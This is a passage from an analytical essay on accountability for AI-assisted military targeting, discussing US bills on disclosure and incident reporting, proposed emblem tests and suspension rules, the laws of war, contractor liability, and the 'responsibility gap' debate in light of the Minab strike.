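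The bill would also require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its unpublished report on Minab within 30 days of completing the final version, the Straits Times reports. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to describe its investigation as unfinished. The committee's Democrats list transparency about the investigation among the priorities the committee adopted. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of other civilian-harm investigations.

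Congress still had no final text in late November 2026, so none of the disclosure clauses was law. The Legal 500 reported on 17 November that Congress had very little time left to negotiate and pass a final text, and Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, described the negotiations as still under way on 28 November.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, is more explicit about records. It covers AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that merges intelligence or recommends targets. Before such a system goes into operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested it, documented its known failure modes, and set up logging and record retention good enough for an investigation. The Pentagon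 would also have to notify Congress and identify the people accountable for the system, normally 15 days in advance but up to 48 hours after first use in extraordinary circumstances.

Gillibrand's bill would also require companies that supply the most powerful models to report certain incidents, some within 72 hours and others within seven days. Most of these are security problems, such as stolen models and poisoned training data. A wrongful strike is not listed, although the defense secretary could add it, and a company might have to report one under a broader clause on "materially concerning model behavior". The bill lets the Pentagon decide what its own logs should contain.

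Just Security calls for Congress to require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms were involved in an incident of civilian harm, which ones, and when, even if they only supported a decision. The Pentagon could object that this would reveal its methods, but naming the system and the kind of error would reveal much less than publishing the target profile. Congress could receive the details in a classified annex, as the rule on waivers already allows.

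### Tests for protected emblems and a rule for suspending systems

Just Security also proposes a test that a targeting algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike where a red cross, red crescent or red crystal was present. These protected emblems mark medical and relief services under the Geneva Conventions. The article argues that developers seem to have left them out of training data or treated them as background. Such software can misclassify aid workers as soldiers because aid workers travel in convoys, sometimes use armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups.

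If an algorithm passed 300 independent trials without a mistake, testers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about 1 percent under the conditions tested. They would also need images taken at night and from different heights, since a painted emblem may not show up on a thermal camera.

One objection is that fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. International law forbids this, and Just Security argues that a side must still protect civilians when its enemy commits crimes. The objection is stronger against software that automatically removes every marked vehicle from the target list than against software that sends marked vehicles to a person for review. Secrecy is a smaller problem here, because the Pentagon could publish whether a system passed without releasing the test images. The test would not have helped at Minab, where the error was in a database.

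Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. He compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. He also cites a Red Cross recommendation to retest or suspend military AI when there are concerns about its reliability, safety or legality.

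The main objection to suspending a system is that it would slow targeting. According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran. At the average rate of the first 38 days, a one-week suspension would have affected about 2,400 targets. Commanders would argue that slower targeting leaves enemy launchers free to fire, and that an enemy could invent civilian deaths to get a useful system switched off. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth clearly favored speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

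A suspension could also leave the faulty part in use. If the Pentagon had switched off Maven after Minab and staff had gone back to building target lists by hand from the same database, the outdated entries would still have been there. Suspending attacks on sites whose entries nobody had recently checked would have been more useful. If the model caused the error, it would make sense to stop using that version. The rule would therefore work best with a quick first audit to find the faulty part, which is only possible if the record already exists.

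### What the law can hold people and states to

A state is responsible for an unlawful strike whether the error came from a person or from software. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation, if the case demands it, for violations of the rules on land warfare. Additional Protocol I repeats the principle. But a mistaken strike is not always a violation, and a victim's family may have no court where it can claim compensation.

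It is harder to hold individuals responsible under criminal law. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, and a mistake of fact can be a defence. An officer who believed that the pipe truck was a launcher would not have committed this crime, even if he was careless. The United States, Israel, Russia and Iran have not joined the court, though it can sometimes try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

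International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough, which matters for the UN mission's findings on Minab. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their statute more strictly.

Lists with a known error rate raise a harder question about intent. Suppose staff tell a commander that one name in ten is wrong, and he approves 100 attacks. He thinks each person is 90 percent likely to be a fighter, but he must also know that some of the 100 will almost certainly be civilians. The court's statute treats a consequence as intended if the person "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that the commander meets this test when the attacks are considered together, but would need a record that someone had told him the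 error rate. The defence would reply that he never meant to attack a civilian and that the law judges each attack separately.

Commanders can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the court's statute, this includes crimes they should have known about. The rule may not apply when software makes the error, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. But US military law punishes dereliction of duty, including negligence, so a commander could face punishment for skipping required checks even if nobody had committed a war crime.

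Contractors are better protected than soldiers. Palantir has disclaimed responsibility for the data in Maven, and a contract may support such a disclaimer. US courts have also been unwilling to hear claims about weapons used in combat. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of the victims' relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States*, relying on an exception for combatant activities. In 1996 the United States, but not the companies, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

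### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous machines create a deeper problem. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine's behaviour if nobody could predict or control it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007.

Sparrow asked who would be to blame if a weapon that selects its own targets attacked the wrong people. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they did not choose this attack. The commander sent the weapon out but did not select its target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody could be responsible for the deaths it caused.

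The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible for choosing the weapon, deciding where and for how long it searches, and supervising it. An officer who orders artillery fire cannot predict where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing close to a village. The comparison works if testers have measured the weapon's errors in similar conditions, as they have measured the spread of the shells. If they have not, the commander is at fault for using a weapon without good reason to trust its behaviour.

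If a well-tested weapon, used with care in suitable conditions, makes an error nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame. But the same can happen when a careful analyst relies on a convincing informant who turns out to be lying, and few people conclude that armies should never use informants. Sparrow's supporters can answer that deaths for which no one is to blame could become much more common with autonomous weapons. This is partly an empirical question, and nobody can settle it without records of how often the weapons err.

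Decision-support systems present nearly the opposite problem, because so many people contribute to each strike. At Minab, those who misfiled the correction, left the database out of date, cut the civilian-harm staff or reportedly ignored warnings can each blame the others. It may be that no single contribution is serious enough to prosecute, even if together they caused the deaths of more than 100 children.

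The blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One example may be the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in the F/A-18 case.

Naming an accountable person before a system goes into use, as Gillibrand's bill and the House draft propose, would make it harder for everyone involved to shift the blame, but it could also produce a scapegoat. Gillibrand's bill tries to avoid this by requiring that the named person, or chain of people, have suitable training, access to the basis for the system's recommendations where technically feasible, and the practical ability to stop using the system. An officer who has 20 seconds to review each name does not meet those conditions, so the commander who set that pace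 should be named instead.
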